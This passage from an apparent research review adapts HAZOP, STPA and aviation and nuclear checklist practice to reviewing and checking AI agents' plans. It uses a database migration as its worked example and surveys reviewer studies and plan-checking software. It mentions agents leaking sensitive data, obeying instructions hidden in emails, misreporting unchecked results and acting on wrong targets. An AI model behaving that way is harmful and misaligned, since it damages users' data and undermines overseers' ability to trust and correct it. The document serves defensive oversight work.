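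| Other than, or reverse | Provided | The agent deletes the new database instead of the old one |

Every guide word fits somewhere in STPA's categories, but "part of" and "other than" no longer have their own prompts. Leveson and Thomas divide "provided" into commands that may never be safe in the context, commands that do too much or too little, and commands in the wrong direction. None of these specifically prompts the analyst to consider the wrong object, as "other than" does. SHERPA's "right action on the wrong object" does so more directly still. The classification also depends on how the analyst defines a command. If reads and writes have separate switches, the "part of" example becomes a command that the agent did not provide.

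STPA also has a prompt for lateness, which the eight guide words lack, and a type for duration, which an analyst using "more" and "less" may or may not think of. The duration type applies only to continuous commands. If the agent turns writes off and on with two separate commands, leaving them off for three hours counts as giving "resume writes" too late. Leveson and Thomas show that the analyst finds the same problem under either type.

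More importantly, STPA requires the analyst to state the context that makes an action unsafe. A HAZOP team can record "agent resumes writes too early" and move on, but an unsafe control action is incomplete without a condition such as "while the application still uses the old server". A reviewer or a program can then check that condition just before the command runs.

STPA also treats checks differently. Comparing the copy with the original changes nothing, so the comparison counts as feedback rather than a command to the database. The unsafe control action is switching the application over while the copy is incomplete. The analyst then asks whether the agent might get no result from the comparison, get a wrong one or misread it. This is more thorough than Bridges and Clark's rule, which is to list a check as a safeguard and not analyse it separately.

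Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible for the categories, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and any command it gives has a time and perhaps a duration. But the analysis can still be incomplete, because somebody has to think of the contexts, and STPA has no finite list of those.

### Starting from a command

The bigger difference is that a team using guide words starts from the steps in the plan, while an STPA analyst starts from the commands the agent can give. The seven-step plan for the database move has no step for returning to the old server, so the team has nothing to apply "skip" to. An STPA analyst who knows that the agent can command a return would ask when failing to do so leads to a hazard, for example when the new server starts losing records.

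STPA also helps analysts find extraneous actions, because it starts from the commands an agent can issue rather than the steps in its plan. For an agent with 50 tools, each with one command, the analyst considers 50 × 4 = 200 combinations of command and type of unsafe control action. These include "delete backup" even if the plan doesn't mention backups. However, the list covers only the actions the analyst knows the agent can take, and an analyst can't list everything an agent could do with a command line.

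For Piper Alpha, an analyst could have written "the supervisor provides the start command for pump A while its relief valve is off". This is easy to write with hindsight, but beforehand the analyst would have had to realise that the valve's condition was part of the context. The method would then have led the analyst to ask how the supervisor would know about the valve.

STPA requires a model of each system's control structure. To build it, somebody has to find out which accounts, tools and approvals exist, what each controller can command and what feedback it gets. A person with a minute to approve a plan doesn't have time to do this. But the structure changes only when the tools, permissions or people change, so a company could analyse it once and check many plans against the resulting constraints.

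In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) also argues that companies could reuse much of the work, and cites a pilot at Google as evidence that the effort is manageable. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects in a service. According to the pilot's account, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made after the incidents, when it is easier to see which defects mattered.

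### What happened when teams ran both methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to workshop presentations for some of the evidence. Leveson developed the accident model behind STPA, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

The most detailed comparison here, *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), is less favourable. It studied a design for driverless machines that carry containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines and people on foot. Three researchers analysed the design with STPA and two others with HAZOP. The two teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, because many hazards came from commands that were late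 or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for these.

The methods differed in what they prompted the team to consider. HAZOP gave little help with flaws in the intended design, whereas STPA can cover a machine that works exactly as designed but still causes a hazard in some conditions. STPA also directs attention to whether a command took effect. The HAZOP team could add its own guide words but found none that suited autonomous machines better.

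This was a small study, and Heikkilä and colleagues relied on the participants' experience instead of counting scenarios. The teams also exchanged some ideas while agreeing on the definition of the system, which may have made their results more similar. The HAZOP covered the parts of a system, so the study doesn't show how STPA compares with guide words applied to a written procedure.

In a 2014 review of methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari reports that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. This is evidence that STPA can add to what those methods find, but not that it always finds everything HAZOP does. Heikkilä and colleagues also list earlier comparisons of STPA with HAZOP in the process industry and on railways. On this evidence, a company that already does good HAZOPs should expect STPA to find some additional hazards involving design, context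 and feedback, but shouldn't count on it to save time.

### From paper analyses to rules for tool calls

Researchers have started to use STPA on AI systems, mostly in theoretical analyses. Mylius analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness, with access to sensitive code, for internal research. The analysis lists 18 hazards but examines only one in detail, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

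The control structure includes the company's staff as well as its software, and this produced some of the most useful findings. In one unsafe control action, staff delay shutting the agent down after an attempted leak. Possible causes include commercial pressure and a security team without the authority to insist on a shutdown. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's steps would be unlikely to find either. Other causes are technical, such as an agent memory reset that nobody verifies.

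The analysis also shows that the four types are harder to apply than they look. It lists a memory reset that fails after the software has sent the command as an unsafe control action. By the handbook's definitions, the command was correct and its execution failed, so this belongs among the loss scenarios. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these problems, and nobody tested the findings on a running system.

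*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses the example of an app that recommends hiking trails. The paper's checklist has six items: a control action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. These are STPA's four types of unsafe control action, with timing separated from order and "too long" from "too short". The longer list adds no new category, but it is easier to use because each item covers only one problem.

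With GPT-4o's help, the researchers identified 145 losses for 20 groups of people and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, which is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some of the 50 don't really fit the handbook's definition of a hazard. For instance, "The system lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution. The checklist was more productive. When the researchers applied it to the decision to change the app's language model, they found that their own monitoring plan didn't ensure that anyone would regularly look at the dashboard. This was a position paper, and they did not test the redesigned app in operation.

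Tetteh and colleagues' software makes a language model fill in all four types of unsafe control action for every command. They also applied STPA to the software itself, found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors, and added a rule that blocks this. In a small adversarial test, 21 rules about how the model should write its analysis raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not help. The test didn't cover the eight rules about logging, exporting and similar functions, which came most directly from the STPA.

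*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to reviewing an agent's actions. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then tells the user's colleagues why. Each tool call is acceptable alone, but harm comes from information passing from one call to the next.

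They derived two requirements and turned them into rules that software could enforce:

- No email may contain information that is private to someone other than the recipient, unless the user agrees.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending.

Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs, then block it, allow it, require a further call or ask the user. The software needs reliable labels for which data are private and what each tool can do, but current tools don't have to supply them.

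Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, where a program searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. This result is stronger evidence than an analysis on paper, but it holds only for that model, for sequences within the length limit, and if the labels are correct. They had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls.

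Doshi and colleagues' adapted process also goes directly from losses to harmful behaviour, without the four types of unsafe control action, and the rules have a gap that the types might have revealed. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could reschedule a high-priority meeting by mistake. Asking when it is unsafe to provide "change an event" would lead to that case, but neither rule prevents it, because the agent could move the wrong meeting, promptly notify everyone and still comply with both.

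## How should a plan be written so that it can be checked?

A reviewer or a program can catch the calendar agent moving the wrong meeting only if the plan specifies which meeting to move. Advice on writing steps this precisely comes mainly from airlines and nuclear power plants, and most of it is based on experience and accident reports rather than experiments.

### Two ways to use a checklist

In 1987 and 1988, two American airliners crashed after their crews took off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. Investigators gave misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of both. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist, so he and Asaf Degani studied the subject for NASA.

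For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. They did not try to produce statistical estimates, so their work is better evidence of how checklist errors happen than of how often they happen.

*Cockpit Checklists*, by Degani and Wiener, describes two main ways to use a list. With a do-list, the pilot reads an item, does it and moves on. With the challenge-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other checks the control and reports its state. The second method catches more errors because the pilots go over the set-up a second time and monitor each other. With a do-list, pilots can easily skip an item after an interruption without noticing.

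An AI agent working through its plan is using a do-list, and having it tick off its own steps adds little protection. To get the benefit of challenge-response, a company would need a separate list of states to verify, such as "the application reads from the new server", and a person or program other than the agent to verify them.

Even with challenge-response, crews often lost the benefit of the check. Some took out the card at night without turning on a light, then recited the list from memory. Others answered as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control. With long lists, crews tended to do each item as they read it, which turned the check back into a do-list. Some aircraft had 76 items to check before starting the engines, and many pilots complained of accidentally skipping items in long lists. Degani and Wiener recommend dividing long lists into groups by system or function.

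A paper list also has no pointer to the next item and no way to track items the crew has put off. One crew in Denver went through the preflight checklist before the fuel arrived and put off the fuel item. About ten minutes after takeoff, they noticed that nobody had fueled the plane. According to the incident report, the fuel was not on board by the end of this checklist in about 75% of departures from Denver, so crews regularly had to rely on memory because of the list's order.

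Degani and Wiener advise putting the most critical items first, usually even if this breaks another rule about order, because interruptions become more likely as time passes. They also advise repeating a very few items that could cause an accident on their own if missed, which pilots call "killer items".

One recommendation is that pilots answer a checklist item with what they see, such as an altimeter reading, instead of "checked" or "set". But a specific answer doesn't prove that anyone looked. Before one crash, the first officer answered the flap check with "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second after hearing the question, although the flaps were not extended. An agent could also write down the expected value without checking it, so it is safer for software to copy the value from the system.

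### Rules for nuclear emergency procedures

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures. The old ones were usually so wordy that an operator might not open them until the plant was stable, according to *Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures*.

The US nuclear regulator, NRC, decided that a one-time review of the new procedures would give no assurance about later revisions. Under NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* (1985), its staff instead reviewed how each plant produced its procedures, including its writer's guide. This argument is even stronger for agents, which may write a new plan for every job. A company could review its instructions for writing plans once and require every plan to follow them, although a plan could still get the facts of its job wrong.

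NRC expects a writer's guide to cover the following, among other things:

- a limit on the number of actions in a step
- the wording of conditions, with a fixed meaning for each logic term
- the placement of warnings
- labels and units that match those in the control room
- steps that verify an action
- aids for keeping one's place

The usual advice is to put a condition before its action. An operator who reads "open the valve if the pressure is below 5 bar" may reach for the valve before reading the condition. For a similar reason, HSE recommends putting each warning immediately before the step it concerns, and any prerequisites at the start of the procedure.

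Some plants adopted a two-column layout. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the left column lists each action and its expected response, and the right column lists what operators should do if they don't get that response.

### Which rules have evidence behind them?

The NRC acknowledges that most of its review guidelines are subjective. An earlier set of recommendations, *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981), is based on established principles of presentation and typical faults in existing procedures. The rules therefore have some basis in experience, but most of them have little support.

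| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Limit the actions in each step | Custom; NRC asks for a limit without giving evidence |
| Put conditions before actions and warnings just before their steps | Custom, with a plausible argument from how people read |
| Use the names on the controls | Custom; NRC and HSE both recommend it without giving evidence |
| State the expected result and what to do without it | Specialists' opinion that the two-column layout is easier to use |
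| Report a value instead of "checked" | Incident reports, though the flap check shows that it can fail |
| Keep lists short or divide them | Pilots' accounts of skipped items |
| Put critical items first | An argument from interruptions, with incidents as examples |
| Help people keep their place | Incidents in aviation; difficulties that nuclear operators had with text procedures |

One reason to help people keep their place in a plan is that operators at boiling water reactors, who had to follow several text procedures at once, often lost track of where they were. Some plants printed the procedures side by side as flowcharts on one large sheet. Barnes, Moore and colleagues (1989), in *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures*, judge these sheets easier to use but not a complete solution. They also cite several studies indicating that conventional flowcharts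 help people make decisions, but they consider the format poor for procedures with many actions and few decisions. Because little research existed, they call their own techniques hypotheses.

Rules based on how people read may matter less when an agent carries out the plan, because a language model receives the whole step before it acts. But precise wording still seems to help, since one model succeeded more often with Schabert and Peters' rewritten procedures.

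### One step, rewritten

Step 5 of the plan for moving the customer database is "Point the application at the new server". It has only one verb, so a reviewer who splits steps by their verbs would not split it. But suppose the application has separate addresses for reading and writing data, so that the step involves two changes. The table below rewrites the step by these rules and adds some lines for the reviewer. DB1 is the old server and DB2 is the new one.

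| Part | Rewritten text | Deviation that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The live application reads from and writes to DB2 only. | Other than: the agent switches a test copy of the application |
| Conditions | Step 4 found no differences. Writes are off. The log contains the address of DB1. | Out of sequence: the agent switches before the comparison ends |
| Warning | Leave writes off until step 6. Any record saved on DB1 now will be missing from DB2. | As well as: the agent also turns writes back on |
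| Action 5a | Set the read address to DB2. | Other than: the agent chooses a server with a similar name |
| Action 5b | Set the write address to DB2. | Part of: the agent changes only the read address |
| Check 5c | Have the application report which server each address reaches. Expected result: DB2 for both. | Skip: the agent saves the settings, but the application never loads them |
| If the result differs | Set both addresses to DB1, resume writes and ask a person. | Other than: the agent improvises a repair |
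| Undo | Set both addresses to DB1. This is safe only before step 6. | Out of sequence: the agent goes back after step 6, and the application loses new records |
| Stop | If writes have been off for one hour, undo this step, resume writes and ask a person. | More: the agent keeps trying while customers wait |

An experienced team might find all of these deviations using only the original sentence, but they would have to supply the missing facts from memory. A reviewer who has never seen the application can find them by questioning each line of the rewritten step. The agent can also use the log entry at step 7 to identify which database to delete.

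### What does a reviewer need?

The performer needs to know what to do next and how to tell whether it worked, but the reviewer has to decide whether anyone should do the step at all. The lines for purpose, conditions, undo and stop therefore matter more to the reviewer. An agent can change both addresses correctly without knowing whether it can change them back, but a reviewer needs to know this to decide how closely to examine the step.

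The best order for reading can also differ from the order of execution. A summary for the reviewer can start with the deletion, even though the database plan itself can't. Degani and Wiener put critical items first because crews get interrupted, and the same reasoning applies to a reviewer who may stop paying attention before step 7. This is an inference from cockpit practice, not a tested result.

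The rewritten text has about 120 words instead of seven, so a plan with seven such steps would take three or four minutes to read, plus time to think about what could go wrong. A person with one minute would probably skim it, as crews did with long checklists. As with the task hierarchy, it makes sense to give full detail only for the riskiest steps, here 5 and 7.

Someone also has to check the added lines, because a confident but false line may be worse than a blank one. An agent can write "this is safe only before step 6" without testing whether going back works.

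### Do people find more errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the opening study, people gave the agent tasks and could edit its plan before it started. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another person noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that agents make many such assumptions at moments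 that nobody can predict during planning, so a better plan would not have revealed all of them.

The researchers then compared three summaries of finished runs. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent's plan if its steps look sensible.

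For the final study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record of the run. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
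| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the clearer display, which would be useful to anyone with many runs to check, but they did not find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

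The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. This may be because the display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. The "expected result" line in a plan could have the same effect if the agent fills in the result itself.

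These numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the rise in participants' confidence about wrong answers only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. More importantly, they judged finished answers to questions rather than looking for a dangerous step before an agent acted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust in the agent. The evidence that a clearer plan will make reviewers faster and more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will help them find more faults.

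### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also stop paying close attention when an agent repeatedly asks for permission, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes this worse. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge each request. They also get less practice at the work as the agent does more of it. As a result, they may be least able to step in when it matters most.

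This position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how many requests it takes before attention drops. The argument is plausible, since airline crews also answered routine checks without looking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make users think, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating the people who check.

They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A person who approves a plan once and then stops watching makes the same assumption. Software can make this safer by comparing each tool call with the approved plan and interrupting the person only when a call differs or an irreversible step is due. But the plan must be worded precisely for this to work, because software can match a tool call to "set the write address to DB2" much more reliably than to "point the application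 at the new server".

Since confidence is a poor guide to how well people review, a company could test its reviewers by adding known faults to some plans and counting how many faults each reviewer finds. The test would also have to include sound plans, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every plan.

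## Which guide words carry over to plans for AI agents, and what must change?

The case for using the guide words on agents' plans is that the words describe steps rather than the people who carry them out. "Skip" applies whether a pump stays off because an operator forgot to start it or because a program never sent the command. This is presumably why Bridges and Clark included computer programs among the procedures a team can analyse.

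The argument against using these lists for AI agents is that they came from work with human operators. A plant operator can reach a limited number of valves and switches, and has familiar weaknesses such as tiredness and distraction. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its account allows. It may also obey instructions hidden in an email, a weakness that nobody compiling these lists had reason to consider.

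The guide words probably describe most of what an agent can visibly do wrong at a step, but they offer little help in seeing why it might happen. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, has failure labels for actions in the wrong order, subtasks left out, unrequested additions and confusion between similar items. These are close to "out of sequence", "skip", "as well as" and "other than". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) groups more than sixty categories of failure from 27 papers into six clusters. Two of the clusters are losing track of the state of a long task and responding unsafely to ambiguous or malicious content. No guide word prompts a reviewer to consider either, though both can lead to a wrong step that a guide word would cover.

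### Earlier transfers to software and robots

By 2000, the UK Ministry of Defence had a standard for HAZOP studies of systems containing programmable electronics. Other researchers then applied guide words to diagrams of software. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) notes that some of them used only omission and commission prompts, but gives no results for their studies. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies guide words to the functions of a system with machine learning, which is closer to an equipment study than to a review of steps.

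Guiochet's method is the most useful precedent for agents. It uses sequence diagrams, which show the messages that people and machines exchange, in order. The analyst applies guide words separately to a message's order, timing, sender and receiver, and contents, and to the condition for sending it. For the receiver, "other than" means the message goes to the wrong object, and "more" means it goes to more objects than intended. A tool call has nearly the same parts, so these definitions transfer easily.

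Three analysts each applied the method to one robot. Each study took less than half a person-month. A colleague then revised it, and experts on the robot checked the results. The table combines deviations in messages with deviations in the conditions for each task.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations given a concrete meaning | Deviations that led to a recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
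| Mobile arm for workshops | 1,694 | 768 | 394 (23%) | 21 |
| Walking aid for patients | 993 | 297 | 157 (16%) | 16 |
| Mobile arm that carries boxes | 2,520 | 152 | 86 (3%) | 28 |

For the walking aid, a simpler workshop review had found six of the 16 hazards. Guiochet's method found all 16, including a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but Guiochet developed the method, and there is no independent list of hazards that both reviews missed. The share of deviations that led to a recommendation varied from 3% to 23% across three projects that Guiochet considers about equally complex, and some of that difference may come from the analysts.

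The counts for each guide word cover only the first robot. They include no results for messages sent to the wrong object, because the study had one person and one robot. They also include none for conditions on messages, because the diagrams had no conditions. These prompts matter most for an agent with many tools and targets.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists HAZOP among more than 100 ways to manage the risks of systems built on language models, but doesn't apply it to a plan. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of procedural guide words on agents' plans, although the field moves fast and one could easily exist. The verdicts and changes proposed here therefore rest on reasoning and indirect evidence.

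### The eight guide words, applied to tool calls

| Guide word | Meaning for a tool call | Example from the database plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The plan lacks a call that a later call depends on | No step redirects a monthly billing job that reads the old database directly | Carries over |
| Skip | The agent does not make the call, or the call has no effect | The call that stops writes times out, and the agent carries on | Carries over |
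| Part of | The call reaches only some of its targets | The tool lists tables 100 at a time, and the agent copies only the first 100 | Carries over |
| More | The call has a wider scope or more permission than the step needs, or the agent repeats it | The agent stops writes for every application on the server | Needs redefinition |
| Less | The call has a narrower scope or less access than the step needs | The agent copies the data with an account that cannot see restricted tables | Needs redefinition |
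| Out of sequence | The agent makes the call before its conditions hold, or after they have stopped holding | The agent sends the calls for steps 5 and 6 together, and writes resume first | Needs redefinition |
| As well as | The agent makes an extra call, or the call has a side effect | The copying tool also saves customer records in a log that other staff can read | Too weak |
| Other than, or reverse | The call acts on the wrong resource or in the wrong direction | The agent swaps source and destination, and copies the empty database over the full one | Needs redefinition |

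The guide word "missing" keeps its meaning, but nobody could learn about the billing job from the seven steps. The people who run the database might mention it, and a log of the programs that connected to the database over the past month would show it.

The guide words "more" and "less" originally concerned amounts and speeds, but few tool calls have an amount that matters. Their scope and permissions matter more. For example, using an administrator's account for a copying step does no harm by itself, but it could make every other mistake at that step worse.

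Repetition also belongs under "more", because agents and the software around them often retry a call that appears to have failed. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for spotting mistakes in household tasks, treats an immediately repeated action with no further effect as harmless, but a repeated tool call may have a further effect. If "delete the oldest backup" succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries the call will delete a second backup.

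For "out of sequence", it makes more sense to check whether the conditions for an agent's call hold than whether the call is in its listed place. This also covers a call that comes too late, after another agent has changed one of those conditions.

The redefinition of "other than" suggests a remedy. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested ways of telling software where to edit a program's code. When the instruction gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% of edits corrupted the file with no error message. When it gave a function's name, 12.7% of edits changed the wrong function because two shared that name. When it quoted the exact text to replace, no edits went to the wrong place, provided the software refused text that matched more than one place. Similarly, a deletion call could include the old database's creation date as well as its address, and fail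 if the database at that address has a different date.

"As well as" is the weakest of the eight guide words. In the counts for the first robot, the analyst found a concrete meaning for "no" at 75 of 91 messages, but for "as well as" at only 13. When the analyst applied "as well as" to the contents of a message, it had a concrete meaning in 2 of 71 cases.

Extra actions can still be the main problem. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested how two small, older models chose which pumps and valves to switch on after a fault in a simulated mixing plant. Neither model left out a device it needed. But when a pump was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini often switched on that pump as well, and 71 of its 184 activations broke the plant's rules. In the MANTRA tests described earlier, by contrast, most failures were missing calls. A likely reason is that the plant software gave the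 models a list of the devices each state required, whereas the MANTRA agents had to work out from a manual what to look up.

### A worksheet for steps 1, 4 and 7

The table below applies the redefined guide words to three steps of the database plan: confirming that the backup can be restored, comparing the copy with the original, and deleting the old database after seven days. It lists three of the eight deviations for each step.

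| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard in the plan | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other than | The agent restores the backup over the live database | Customers lose every change since the backup | None | Use an account that cannot write to the live database |
| 1 | Less | The agent opens the backup file but does not restore it | The backup may be useless when the company needs it | None | Require a restored database that passes a set of test searches |
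| 1 | More | The agent restores all the customer data to a test server that any employee can read | Private data leak inside the company | None | Name a test server with the same access rules as the live one |
| 4 | Skip | The comparison times out, and the agent continues | The application may run on incomplete data | The seven-day wait, if somebody looks for missing records | Block step 5 until a result arrives |
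| 4 | Less | The agent's account cannot see restricted tables, so the copy and the comparison both leave them out | The comparison finds no differences although tables are missing | None | Compare with a second account that can read everything |
| 4 | As well as | The comparison tool "repairs" differences by changing the original | The company loses its reference for judging the copy | The backup from step 1 | Give the agent read-only access to the original |
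| 7 | Missing | The monthly billing job still reads the old database | Billing fails up to a month after the move | The seven-day wait, which is too short | Check a month of connection records first |
| 7 | More | The agent deletes the whole server, including another team's database | The other team loses its data | None | Permit the deletion of one named database |
| 7 | Other than | The agent takes the address from the application's current settings | The agent deletes the live database | None | Record the old address before step 5 |

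Six of the nine rows concern steps 1 and 4, which are meant only to check something. Under Bridges and Clark's rule, a team would not analyse these steps separately. The rule suits a plant because looking at a valve doesn't move it. But an agent often checks something by taking an action, such as a test restore that writes an entire database somewhere.

In the row about restricted tables, an account that lacks permission to read the tables during copying also lacks it during the comparison, so the comparison won't show that they are missing. This resembles an operator verifying a valve seconds after closing it.

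A made-up example can't show how often a reviewer would find such problems in a real plan, or how many useless rows they would have to write first.

### What else the review needs

The most important change is to judge each step against the user's goal as well as the text of the plan. Suppose the agent drops step 3 and instead uses a built-in feature that keeps the new database continuously synchronized with the old one. Under a strict reading this is a "skip", but it may be a better way to make the copy. A sensible rule from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) is that leaving the reference path is not in itself a logic error if the alternative is feasible and meets the task's constraints. The reviewer still has to examine the alternative, since a feature that copies every change will also copy a mistaken deletion.

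Verification steps need their own rows, both for the reasons the worksheet shows and because the smaller models in the MANTRA tests failed mostly by leaving out lookups. Filling in a row takes about a minute, and a skipped check may be the only step that would have caught a bad copy before the agent deleted the original.

Four further prompts cover matters that a reviewer could easily miss with the eight guide words.

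| Prompt | Question about the step | Example from the database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Untested assumption | What does the agent take to be true without checking? | Somebody wrote in a ticket that nothing else uses the old database, and the agent believes it |
| Authority | Who has allowed this action, and does the permission still apply? | The approval for step 7 dates from before the move, when nobody knew about the faults found since |
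| Reversibility | What would it take to undo this, and when does that stop working? | Deleting the database also deletes its automatic backups |
| Stopping | When should the agent give up, and in what state should it leave the system? | The test restore keeps failing, and each attempt leaves files behind until the disk is full |

The first and third questions have some support from *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), which tests agents with difficult simulated users. In one failure from its taxonomy, the agent trusts a user's report without verifying it. In another, the user confirms one of several items in an order, and the agent acts irreversibly on that item before checking whether the others also need attention. Users designed to expose weaknesses will provoke such failures more often than ordinary users, so these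 cases show that the questions are worth asking but not how often the answers will matter.

The argument for "authority" rests mainly on incidents such as the cloud outage in which Amazon's Kiro agent had inherited an engineer's access. "Stopping" has a precedent in the mixing plant, where a safety system takes over if the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time.

Because "as well as" is so weak, each row also needs a list of permitted effects, with everything else forbidden. For step 4, the only permitted effect would be reading the two databases. A list of permitted tools is easier to write but much less useful. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a voice assistant for a desktop computer that rejects any plan that uses a tool outside a list of 11, has more than eight steps, or contains one of about 30 forbidden patterns, such as a command for erasing a disk. But one of the 11 tools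 presses keys, which lets the assistant do nearly anything a user can.

Finally, the review has to be repeated when the plan changes. Sinha's assistant automatically runs the same filter on every sub-plan and on every new set of actions after a failure. Sinha evaluated the assistant only qualitatively, so we don't know how many bad plans the filter stops. A human reviewer only needs to recheck the changed steps and any later steps that depend on them. If the agent replaces the copying method at step 3, the reviewer should recheck the comparison and the deletion, but not the backup.

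### How many prompts is that?

Applying eight guide words to each of seven steps gives 56 prompts, and applying the two guide phrases gives 14. A reviewer can reduce the 56 by using all eight words only at steps where a mistake would be hard to undo, which are steps 6 and 7. After step 6, going back to the old server would lose new records.

This screening is flawed because the deletion is safe only if steps 1 and 4 worked, even though both are easy to repeat. It is better to apply the full set to the irreversible steps and to the checks they rely on. The times in the table assume about 1.2 minutes per prompt, the pace of the Phillips study. They are probably too low for the two guide phrases, because each covers several kinds of error.

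| Method | Calculation | Prompts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight guide words everywhere | 7 × 8 | 56 | 69 |
| Two guide phrases everywhere | 7 × 2 | 14 | 17 |
| Eight words at steps 6 and 7, two phrases elsewhere | 2 × 8 + 5 × 2 | 26 | 32 |
| Eight words at steps 1, 4, 6 and 7, two phrases elsewhere | 4 × 8 + 3 × 2 | 38 | 47 |
| The same, with the four new prompts at steps 1, 4, 6 and 7 | 38 + 4 × 4 | 54 | 66 |

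Screening therefore offsets the time the new prompts add but doesn't shorten the review. Even the shortest version is far too long for an approver who has one minute. A company that moves databases regularly could have a team study the usual plan once, keep the worksheet, and ask approvers to check only what differs each time. For a plan that nobody has seen before, software has to do some of the checking.

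### Software that checks a plan before it runs

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on the whole plan, on each action just before it runs, and on the record afterwards. Software can reject a bad plan before anything irreversible happens, but only if the complete plan exists. Checking action by action works when the agent plans as it goes, but the software can't examine steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

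*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two kinds. People first turn a company's policies into formal rules with a language model's help. The agent then writes its plan in a restricted programming language, with every branch spelled out, and a theorem prover checks that no path through the plan breaks a rule or gets stuck. If the check fails, the agent gets a description of the fault and up to eight more attempts. A separate monitor then checks each tool call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

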